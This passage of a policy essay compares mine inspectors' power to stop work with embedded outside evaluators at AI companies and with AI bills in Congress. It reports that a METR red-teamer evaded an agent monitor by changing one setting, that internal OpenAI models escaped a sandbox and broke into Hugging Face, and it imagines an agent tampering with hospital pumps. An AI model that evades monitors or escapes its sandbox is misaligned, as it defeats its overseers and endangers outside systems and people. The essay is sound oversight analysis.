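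The researchers ran more than 200 versions of the analysis and deliberately chose the one most favorable to MSHA. In that version, a 10% increase in inspections with a withdrawal order was associated with 1.6% fewer injuries, and the same increase in inspections with a fine was associated with 2.5% fewer. No other version met their criteria, and most showed no significant effect. With that many versions, one favorable result could easily occur by chance.

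Kniesner and Leeth then calculated that preventing one injury would take 3,584 extra inspections. These would cost about $464,000 in inspectors' pay, roughly twice the value they put on avoiding the injury. They concluded that a quarter of MSHA's enforcement budget should be moved to programs such as heart disease screening.

This calculation appears to contain a serious mistake. It uses the estimated fall in injuries at one mine as the total, instead of adding up the falls at all 572 mines. By the study's own percentages, if MSHA had carried out 1% more inspections, or about 2,500 over the 15 years, injuries would have fallen by about 0.4%, or nearly 380. That is one injury prevented for every seven inspections, at a cost of less than $1,000 in pay.

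So the paper is poor evidence that inspections cost more than they are worth, though it is better evidence that their effect was hard to detect. Even that finding is incomplete, because the paper leaves out inspections of ventilation systems, which it classes as a health matter even though poor ventilation also causes explosions.

Gmeiner and Gmeiner got clearer results by studying a sudden increase in inspections. In October 2007 MSHA announced that it would complete every inspection the law required, after years of missing some. It moved inspectors where it needed them most and used nearly 190,000 hours of overtime in the following fiscal year. Some local offices increased their inspections much more than others, so the researchers could compare mines covered by different offices.

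Accidents fell below their earlier trend at mines whose office was in the top half for increases. By the end of 2009, the estimated reduction was about 42% at surface mines and 22% at underground mines. Regular inspections had risen by 41% at these surface mines and 11% at the underground ones. The researchers found no such change at the other mines.

In the raw averages, underground mines with the larger increase in inspections had 9% fewer accidents after the announcement than in the months before it, while the other underground mines had 12% fewer. The estimated benefit arises because accidents at the other mines were already declining before 2007. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have continued their earlier trends, which is plausible but hard to check, particularly because a recession began soon after the announcement.

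The same study found no effect from a large increase in fines in April 2007. In MSHA's example, the average fine at one coal mine would have risen from $68 to $586. Very large penalties may work better. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found that after coal mines received a "flagrant" violation, injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%. Some of the drop in injuries might have happened anyway, because a mine is likely to receive such a violation when its safety is at its worst.

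Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied how underground coal mines changed after deaths, using data from 2000 to 2014. In the second year after a disaster that killed at least five people, other mines in the same state had 17% fewer minor accidents and 83% fewer deaths per hour worked. They also produced 11% less coal per hour. MSHA did not inspect these mines noticeably more, so something else made them more careful, perhaps public anger or managers' fear.

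After a single death at a mine, by contrast, inspections there were 23% above average in the second year and minor accidents fell by 14%, but serious accidents did not fall significantly. The comparison suggests that companies can prevent many more deaths than extra inspections lead them to prevent. But only five mines had disasters in those years and deaths are rare, so the 83% figure is probably very imprecise.

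Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014), in *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, found that increases in enforcement from 2003 to 2010 predicted reductions in injuries ranging from almost nothing to 18%. The type and focus of the citations seemed to matter more than their number or the size of the fines.

### No test of imminent danger orders alone

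None of these studies examines orders under section 107(a) separately. Kniesner and Leeth combined them with the other withdrawal orders, which were five times as numerous, and counted only orders for serious violations, so an order for a danger that violated no standard would not appear in their results. Gmeiner and Gmeiner counted inspections whether or not the inspector ordered anyone out.

In 2018 Eiter and colleagues noted that researchers had not analyzed imminent danger orders before. Their study and the later study of falls described the dangers that led to the orders, but neither tested whether accidents declined afterwards.

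Someone could test whether the orders make mines safer by using MSHA's list of orders since 2000 to compare accidents at each mine before and after an order with accidents at similar mines. The main problem is that inspectors write orders when conditions are unusually bad, and those conditions would often improve without an order. A better test would use a policy that made some districts issue more orders than others for reasons unrelated to safety. MSHA's 2014 plan to use the power more often might be such a policy if some districts followed it and others didn't.

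Until someone does this, the case for the orders rests on the individual dangers they end and on broader evidence about inspections. That evidence makes some benefit likely, but it doesn't measure how much section 107(a) orders improve safety.

### Reporting orders to investors

Congress made an order more burdensome for some companies in July 2010, three months after the Upper Big Branch explosion. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation, applies to companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and run a mine, either directly or through a subsidiary. Most of these companies have publicly traded shares. The detailed rules in the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) took effect in January 2012.

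Publicly traded mining companies must include their mine safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. Whenever they receive an imminent danger order, they must also file a Form 8-K, which is for news that should not wait for the next regular report. The requirement has no exception for small orders, so an order about a driver on top of a truck without a harness can require the same form as a methane order that closes a mine.

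MSHA already published this information on its website, so *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could study the effect of showing it to investors. The paper compared mines whose owners had to file the reports with mines whose owners did not. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 owners registered with the SEC, and measured citations per hour of inspection so that a change in inspectors' time would not distort the result.

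*Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, reports that the disclosures reduced citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%. Three of the four researchers worked at the business school.

The comparison is fairly strong. Both groups of mines faced the same safety standards and the same agency, so a general change at MSHA should have affected both. Companies might have hidden some injuries to improve their reports, but that would not explain the fall in citations, which inspectors write.

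The timing weakens the comparison between listed and private mine owners. Massey was a listed company, and the explosion at its mine may have frightened the directors of other listed companies more than it frightened private owners. Those directors might then have improved safety even without section 1503. MSHA also began impact inspections in April 2010, which could have affected the two groups differently if one had more mines with poor records.

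Investors seem to react to the orders. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed one. That is $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion, while the order itself carries no fine. Mutual funds sold more of their shares in a company when it disclosed an order in a Form 8-K than when the order appeared only on MSHA's website.

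The size of the reaction is uncertain. Chicago Booth reports that the median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a company filed the form than when the news appeared only on the website. Combined with the average loss of 0.39%, this would suggest that prices rose when companies did not file, which is hard to believe. The two figures come from different versions of the research and may measure slightly different things.

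Disclosure gives a listed company a reason to avoid even a ten-minute order and to contest one after it has ended, although investors will have seen the news long before any ruling. A private quarry has neither incentive. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from reporting imminent danger orders, because the same law made the companies start publishing the rest of their safety records.

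### How much time inspectors spend at mines

The power is useless at a mine that no inspector visits. MSHA's yearly tables do not give the number of inspectors, but they do give the average time spent inspecting each mine:

| | Coal, 2010 | Coal, 2025 | Metal and nonmetal, 2010 | Metal and nonmetal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection hours per mine | 257 | 224 | 22 | 21 |
| Miners | 133,793 | 62,901 | 225,033 | 264,564 |
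| Approximate inspection hours per miner | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Elevated enforcement actions | 2,794 | 426 | 3,243 | 1,351 |
| Approximate actions per 1,000 inspection hours | 5.5 | 2.1 | 11.8 | 5.5 |

Inspection time per miner has fallen by roughly a fifth since 2010. In coal, the drop only returns it to about its 1984 level of 3.0 hours per miner.

Inspectors also take severe action less often for each hour they spend at mines. Since 2010, this elevated enforcement has fallen by more than half per hour in both industries, while citations per hour have fallen much less. This could mean that mines have fewer serious violations, or that inspectors and their managers have become more reluctant to stop work. The death rate in metal and nonmetal mines does not suggest that safety improved, since it was .0085 in 2010 and .0105 in 2025. But those rates represent only 15 and 23 deaths, so the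 increase is weak evidence that the mines became more dangerous.

It is also unclear what share of required inspections MSHA now completes. Its tables show a completion rate of 100% each year from 2009 to 2015 and no rate for any year since. The 100% figures may be too high, because supervisors approved incomplete inspections at Upper Big Branch.

These figures end in September 2025, so they do not cover any later changes to MSHA's staff or offices. Hours per mine can also stay steady for a while despite a shortage of inspectors if the remaining ones work overtime, as they did in 2008. Gmeiner and Gmeiner found that hiring largely determined which offices increased their inspections after 2007. If MSHA loses inspectors and does not replace them, there will probably be fewer inspections and more accidents.

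## Who inspects AI companies in 2026 and what they may order

In 2026, the closest equivalent to a mine inspector at an AI company is an outside evaluator invited by the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. The evaluators assess and report, but the company still decides whether to stop training, using or releasing a model. Members of Congress have proposed letting the federal government block a model.

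### Two early visits

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models through a remote connection. Such tests can show what a model can do but reveal little about how the company uses it internally or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the company instead, and describes the first two attempts.

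In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to find ways around the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks largely by themselves. One monitor covered only activity labeled as coming from the program Claude Code, so changing a single setting was enough to avoid it. METR also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

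An evaluator with no authority can therefore get a hazard removed quickly, at least when the company wants to know about it. METR's public report describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused.

The second visit followed an accident in which models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments, and broke into the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They planned to stay two days but stayed six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the visit.

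Unlike an MSHA inspector after a mine accident, the investigators could not close anything, and they depended on the company even for the evidence.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He wanted them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, during and after training. He did not mention any power to stop work.

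Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

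The METR team came next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, sets out the main terms for METR:

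- Six METR staff get company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors use.
- Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built.
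- METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction hid.

Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but METR's staff work for a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in, not for a regulator.

Gyges had made a similar objection a month earlier, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also doubted METR's independence. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The October terms address part of this criticism by preventing Anthropic from blocking a report. But they give METR no authority, so its main way to pressure the company is to publish.

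How much METR can publish therefore matters, and its report of November 5 on Anthropic is a discouraging example. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August 12, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data on computing power, staffing, test scores and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from AI itself.

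On November 27 Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

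Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how it trains models would interest its competitors. But a right to redact is hard to call narrow if it covers most of the key evidence. METR started this work two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, so those terms may not have applied to these redactions.

The loss also hurts METR more than it would hurt MSHA, because a mine inspector's order takes effect whether or not the public has seen the evidence. METR has to persuade its readers, and here it had to do that without most of its best material.

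### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that the company would also give evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described this pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but agreed that it had not kept the promise.

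Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It will check whether training rewarded such behavior, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the access it has agreed to. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment to test OpenAI's monitoring.

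Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right and makes Goodfire the least inspector-like of the four.

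| Examiner | On site | What they can see | What they can order | Who decides on a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSHA inspector at a mine | Yes, by legal right | The whole mine | Everyone out of the dangerous area | The inspector |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, six people | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors can see | Nothing | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Nothing | OpenAI |
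| METR at OpenAI | Yes | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behavior and monitoring records from one training run | Nothing | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, for six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Nothing | OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes | The inner workings of models | Nothing | OpenAI |

All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavorable. It can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may then explain how the removal affects the conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

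Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI against careless remarks, but it also prevents an employee who knows about a problem from getting it into a report without management's help or independent proof. MSHA, by contrast, passes a miner's complaint to the mine operator without the miner's name.

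Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any extra access Transluce requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

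The agreement's most important condition forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will examine at least one. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so the public may learn least about the kind of system that has already caused an accident. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

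### When an evaluator finds something dangerous

Charnock and colleagues consider four arrangements for an evaluator who thinks a model is about to cause serious harm, none of which lets the evaluator stop the work. The arrangements are no formal procedure, a report to a senior employee responsible for safety, a report to the board or a similar body, and a report to the government.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies start with the senior employee and refer serious or unresolved concerns to the board. At Anthropic, the oversight body could be its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the company then fails to deal with an especially serious case, such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluators could send government officials a largely unredacted report. They admit that this will be hard to arrange while the assessments are voluntary, because companies may not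 invite evaluators who can report them.

Their caution is understandable, but a board is slow to respond to an emergency, because a committee of directors has to meet and hear from the evaluator, and probably from management too. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. But it describes this process as a way to settle disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions of its work, so it is not an emergency procedure.

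Keeping evaluators on site all the time solves the problem of advance warning that MSHA had at Upper Big Branch, because there is no arrival to warn anyone about. But Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators cannot see. They also list unannounced assessments as a possible arrangement, but recommend continuous ones.

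An Illinois law, SB 315, already requires large AI developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. These provisions ensure some outside scrutiny, but an annual audit is no use against a danger that might arise at any time.

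Charnock and colleagues draw precedents from on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking, meat production, and food and drug manufacturing. They do not include mines, although a mine inspector's power to act alone is directly relevant to their question about escalation.

### Blocking powers proposed in Congress

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give the government the stronger power to block unsafe models. They also wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

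A separate bipartisan bill cites the Hugging Face break-in. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". This power could reach much further than an imminent danger order, since a system may be capable of causing a catastrophe without being likely to cause one soon.

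Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its most advanced models. The company may pay them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill must report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
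3. The government may block the model's release or use if there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. The draft bill would also override some state laws.

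Anthropic's draft uses the word "imminent", but its threshold is far higher than the Mine Act's. Under the Act, an inspector can clear part of a mine to protect one plumber. Even the Upper Big Branch mine explosion would fall short of the draft's casualty figure. The draft's reporting deadline is also loose, because it runs from the end of the assessment. An evaluator who spots the danger in the first week of a long assessment would have no duty under that deadline to report it until the work is finished.

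Three more proposals were pending in Congress as of December 4, 2026. The AI newsletter Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike Anthropic's draft, none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest on standards, because it sets no binding federal ones for safety. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, whereas section 107(a) lets a mine operate until an inspector finds an imminent danger. Requiring approval would give the government time to consider a model before its release, but would not by itself cover a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face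 accident.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would reach furthest into the companies by placing government evaluators on site. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

An evaluator under the SAFE AI Act would be more like an MSHA inspector than anyone now working at Anthropic or OpenAI, because the evaluator would answer to the government and would not need the company's invitation. But working inside the company would not by itself give the evaluator the power to stop work there. The Mine Act authorizes the inspector to issue the order, whereas these proposals give blocking powers to the government or one of its departments, which would first have to hear from the people on site and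 agree with them.

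## Whether an inspector at an AI company could hold the same power

A mine inspector can stop work alone and on the spot. None of the evaluators now at Anthropic or OpenAI can stop anything, and the bills before Congress would give that power to the government or one of its departments. Congress never set out its case for the inspector's power step by step, but the committee reports and court decisions imply an argument with seven premises:

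1. An inspector is there when the danger appears.
2. The inspector can recognize it within minutes.
3. Obeying the order ends people's exposure to the danger.
4. The order can cover a small area.
5. A mistaken order costs little compared with the harm that a delay could do.
6. A later review corrects mistakes.
7. The inspector is competent and independent of the company.

If all seven are true, waiting for a superior or a judge adds danger and gains very little. The argument matters only when a company disagrees or hesitates, because a willing company will fix a hazard without an order.

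### Being there and recognizing the danger

Inspectors are usually somewhere else when a mine becomes dangerous. They spend about 1% of the year's working hours at a typical quarry, and nobody from MSHA had been at Upper Big Branch's working longwall face in the 13 days before the mine exploded. The power works best on dangers that are still there when the inspector arrives, such as a missing machine guard. It also works on dangers so common that a visit is likely to catch one, such as a driver climbing onto his load without a harness.

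An evaluator who works at an AI company every day is in a better position, but being on site isn't enough. AI agents act inside computers, many at once and at all hours, so the evaluator also needs access to live records of their actions. METR's monitoring records at OpenAI cover only one training run.

Covering nights and weekends would also be hard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) sets a minimum of 50 hours of inspection a year at each site during nights, weekends and holidays. A year has more than 5,600 such hours, so the minimum covers less than 1% of them. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one evaluator on duty around the clock would take about five people, and METR has six at Anthropic.

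Some harm would be done before any person could react, so a company needs automatic cutoffs, just as a mine operator must withdraw miners when methane reaches 1.5%, without waiting for an inspector. An inspector's order is useful against a danger that lasts for minutes or days, or that might come back. Robert Coy, the plumber, was under the belt for no more than ten seconds, but he could have gone back for another block.

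An inspector can often see a missing harness from across a quarry. Recognizing the danger was much harder at Island Creek's mine, where inspectors had to infer the presence of explosive gas from readings at cracks in a wall.

AI poses both kinds of danger. An evaluator with the right records could quickly see that an agent has logged in to another company's live system, whereas working out what a model would do after its release can take weeks. Spotting such a login should also be quicker than reconstructing a whole incident, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face break-in. They spent six days at OpenAI and still left much of the analysis to AI agents. Inspector Gerry Boring ordered Coy out after only a glance and one question, and the dispute about headroom came later, at the hearing.

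An evaluator would also need to ask whether an apparent break-in was a security test. Companies arrange deliberate attacks on their own systems, and the records of these tests can look much like those of a real break-in.

Nuclear regulation is a more worrying precedent. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* quotes a 1997 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Current and former Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors had told the GAO that it was hard to know which plants were safe and that the agency's guidance on shutdowns had gaps. The federal government had regulated nuclear power for decades by then, and AI evaluators have far less to base such judgments on.

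### What the order would stop

A mining order protects miners by moving them away from a danger such as gas, even if the danger remains. At an AI company, the people in danger are mostly elsewhere, for example in a hospital whose computers an agent has entered, and the evaluator cannot move them. Sending the company's engineers home would not protect them and might remove the people who could fix the problem.

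So the order would have to stop the machine. Mining has some precedent for this: one inspector's order took two scoops out of service, and another's stopped a truck without brakes. But a truck is harmless once parked, whereas an agent may have started programs on someone else's computers before anyone stops it, and an order addressed to the AI company cannot stop those programs. Stopping an agent halfway through a change could also leave the other system broken. The best answer is to let repair staff keep working, as section 104(c) does in a mine. The order would still be worth giving, but it might only reduce the danger. If the company has already published a model for anyone to download, an order would not affect the downloaded copies.

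An AI inspector would also find it harder to decide how much to stop. A mine inspector can limit an order to a roller or a section of tunnel, but a building is usually the wrong unit for AI. Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, beyond single data centers, according to Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Closing one site could therefore halt a training run that also uses several others, and could cut off customers who have nothing to do with the problem.

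An order against one agent's accounts or one training run would be much narrower. The evaluator could learn which accounts or run to name only from the company's records.

### What a mistake would cost

Rental prices give a rough idea of the cost of idling a large cluster. Nebius, which rents out computing power, raised its rates on October 1, 2026. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* gives the new price of one Nvidia B200, a recent accelerator, as $8.50 an hour. For a cluster of 100,000:

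100,000 chips × $8.50 an hour × 24 hours = $20.4 million a day

With the older H100, at $4.50 an hour, the figure is $10.8 million. With the newer B300, at $9.50, it is $22.8 million.

These are list prices, and a company that owns its chips loses less. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis has 670,000 accelerators and required $48.7 billion of capital, or about $73,000 per chip. If everything lasts five years, that is $1.66 an hour for each chip, so leaving 100,000 of them idle for a day wastes about $4 million.

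Other costs raise the figure. The company may be unable to rent replacement chips, since SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. The company also loses any training done since it last saved the model. If a competitor releases a similar model first, the delay could cost far more than the chips, though that loss can't be calculated from price lists.

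A one-day stop is expensive but can still be worth it. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage. Counting only money, a stop that costs $20.4 million is worth the cost if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing damage of that size.

The length of the order changes this calculation enormously:

| Length of the stop | Cost for 100,000 B200s at the rental price |
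|---|---|
| 10 seconds | About $2,400 |
| 1 hour | $850,000 |
| 1 day | $20.4 million |
| 1 week | $142.8 million |

Mining orders span the same range of durations, all under the same statutory language. Boring's order ended as soon as someone had talked to the plumber about the hazard. Island Creek's second order kept a whole mine clear from December 13 to 20, 1990. It makes sense to let one person act on thin evidence when the stop lasts seconds. But during a week-long stop, other people have plenty of time to examine the evidence, so there is little reason to rely on one person's judgment throughout.

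How long an order lasts depends on the condition for lifting it. Since 1977 an imminent danger order has lasted until both the danger and its cause are gone. This works for a conveyor with a missing guard, because someone can fit one in 20 minutes. If an AI agent does something dangerous because of how its developer trained it, removing the cause could take months, and proving that it was gone might be hard. An order that began by cutting off one agent for a few seconds could then keep the model out of use indefinitely. The 1969 rule, which required only the danger to end, might suit a field order better, with the slower question of the cause left to someone more senior.

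Suddenly stopping a model that the public already uses could also hurt people, because hospitals or emergency services may depend on it. The Mine Act did not require the inspector at Cottonwood to weigh the back injuries that his order might cause, but an evaluator would have to consider the harm from stopping a model, at least if it is widely used.

### Correcting mistakes afterwards

A mining company that gets an order vacated cannot recover what it lost. Review would help an AI company even less, because the delayed model might be out of date by the time the company won.

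AI has one advantage here over mines, where nobody can recreate the same air for a later test. A company can save an exact copy of a model along with records of what an agent did, so a judge's experts could repeat the evaluator's test months later under the same conditions.

But the company holds those copies and records. Anthropic has already declined to give a parliamentary committee chair the full version of METR's November report. A reviewer would need a legal right to see everything in confidence. Without it, the reviewer could not fairly decide whether to uphold the evaluator's order or overturn it at the company's request.

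Review can also correct an order that a company challenges because it thinks the order was wrong, but nobody holds a hearing when an inspector fails to issue an order that was needed. At Upper Big Branch, these omissions mattered much more than mistaken orders.

### Competence and independence

MSHA takes about two years to train an inspector fully, and some of the lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had barely half that much training. An AI evaluator with the power to stop work would need to know the company's systems at least as well as a trained inspector knows a mine. Most people with that knowledge have worked in the industry or have friends there, as some of METR's staff do.

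The NRC has the same problem and manages it with rules. Some of its roughly 150 resident inspectors came from the nuclear industry. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, inspectors take a qualification exam before a board of at least three people, and refresher training every three years on their plant's type of reactor. They must disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, and the agency discourages them from socializing with plant employees. They can stay at one plant for no more than ten years, up from a limit of seven as recently as 2022.

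An AI agency could copy these rules, but the current evaluators would still have a more basic weakness, which is that the companies choose them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and a company can decide not to invite an evaluator back. Mine operators do not choose their inspectors. A company could promise by contract to obey an evaluator's order, but it could also end the contract. Congress would probably have to make the evaluator a government employee to give her a power that the company cannot take back. Operators could already object to mine inspectors under the Appointments Clause, and that objection would be stronger against a private person who could halt a business by federal order.

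### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose an evaluator discovers that an agent under test has entered a hospital's live network and is changing the settings on infusion pumps. The company's engineers think the hospital may be simulated and want an hour to check.

The mining tests would support an order here. Patients could get a fatal dose at any moment, which satisfies the 1991 rule that a danger be impending. The engineers' plan to look into it soon would not count against the order, because the Commission assumes work continues as before until someone removes the hazard. If the hospital later turns out to be simulated, the order could still stand, provided the evaluator reasonably checked what she could in the time she had. The order could cover just one agent and its accounts.

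If the agent is copying a retailer's customer records instead, stopping it is just as urgent, but the copying would not be an imminent danger under the Mine Act, which requires a threat of death or serious physical harm. The Act's definition would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either, since breaking into an AI company's systems doesn't usually put anyone's life at risk.

Suppose another company is still training a model that it plans to release in three weeks, and tests suggest that the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The possible harm is far worse than at any mine, but the mining standard for imminent danger would not support an order today, because nobody outside the company can use the model yet and the company can still remove the hazard by postponing the release.

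The evidence for an order would also need more work. In FMSHRC's *MSHA v. Utah Power & Light* (1991), the inspector's visibility tests were not enough because they left out actual working conditions. A test of an unfinished model is open to the same objection if it leaves out safeguards the company plans to add. The test could also understate the danger, because further training may make the model more capable.

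An evaluator might reply that someone could steal the model, or misuse it from inside the company, before the release. She would need facts showing that this was likely to happen soon. The Commission similarly required evidence of a spark as well as gas.

The definition fits an irreversible release badly. If the company is going to let anyone download the model, the danger is not yet imminent while an order could still prevent it, and once the model is out, an order comes too late. This seems a good reason to have a separate procedure for releases rather than stretch a power meant for emergencies. Three weeks is long enough for a procedure like the one in section 107(b), in which the inspector gives notice of a danger that is not yet imminent and the Secretary decides what to do.

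Finally, an inspector walking through a data center would see much the same thing whether the chips were training a dangerous model or producing weather forecasts. In both cases, the fans, cables and power meters could look normal.

This inspector could not support an order. At VP-3 the inspectors at least had gas readings from the edge of the gob, and FMSHRC still found those readings insufficient without a likely source of ignition. The data center's own staff may not know what the machines are doing either, because tenants may be using them. Heffernan notes that SpaceXAI's Memphis campus has tenants.

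A data center inspector could act on a call from an evaluator who has seen the model's records, much as MSHA supervisor Kenneth Ely went to a mine at night because a miner had called him. But then the evaluator would make the judgment, and the inspector would only check that the right machines had stopped. Staffing this would be expensive. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) shows 76 operating sites among the largest that Epoch AI tracks. Two inspectors at each site would come to 152 people, about as many as the NRC's resident inspectors.

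### How meat and nuclear inspectors stop work

Two other kinds of US inspector spend their working days at the sites they oversee, as an embedded evaluator does. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) puts inspectors in meat and poultry plants for the Department of Agriculture. FSIS's *Rules of Practice* (2018), a training manual, describes three steps with increasingly severe effects:

- An inspector in the plant can stop or slow a production line, reject a piece of equipment or hold back a product, without notice. The company can appeal to the inspector's supervisor.
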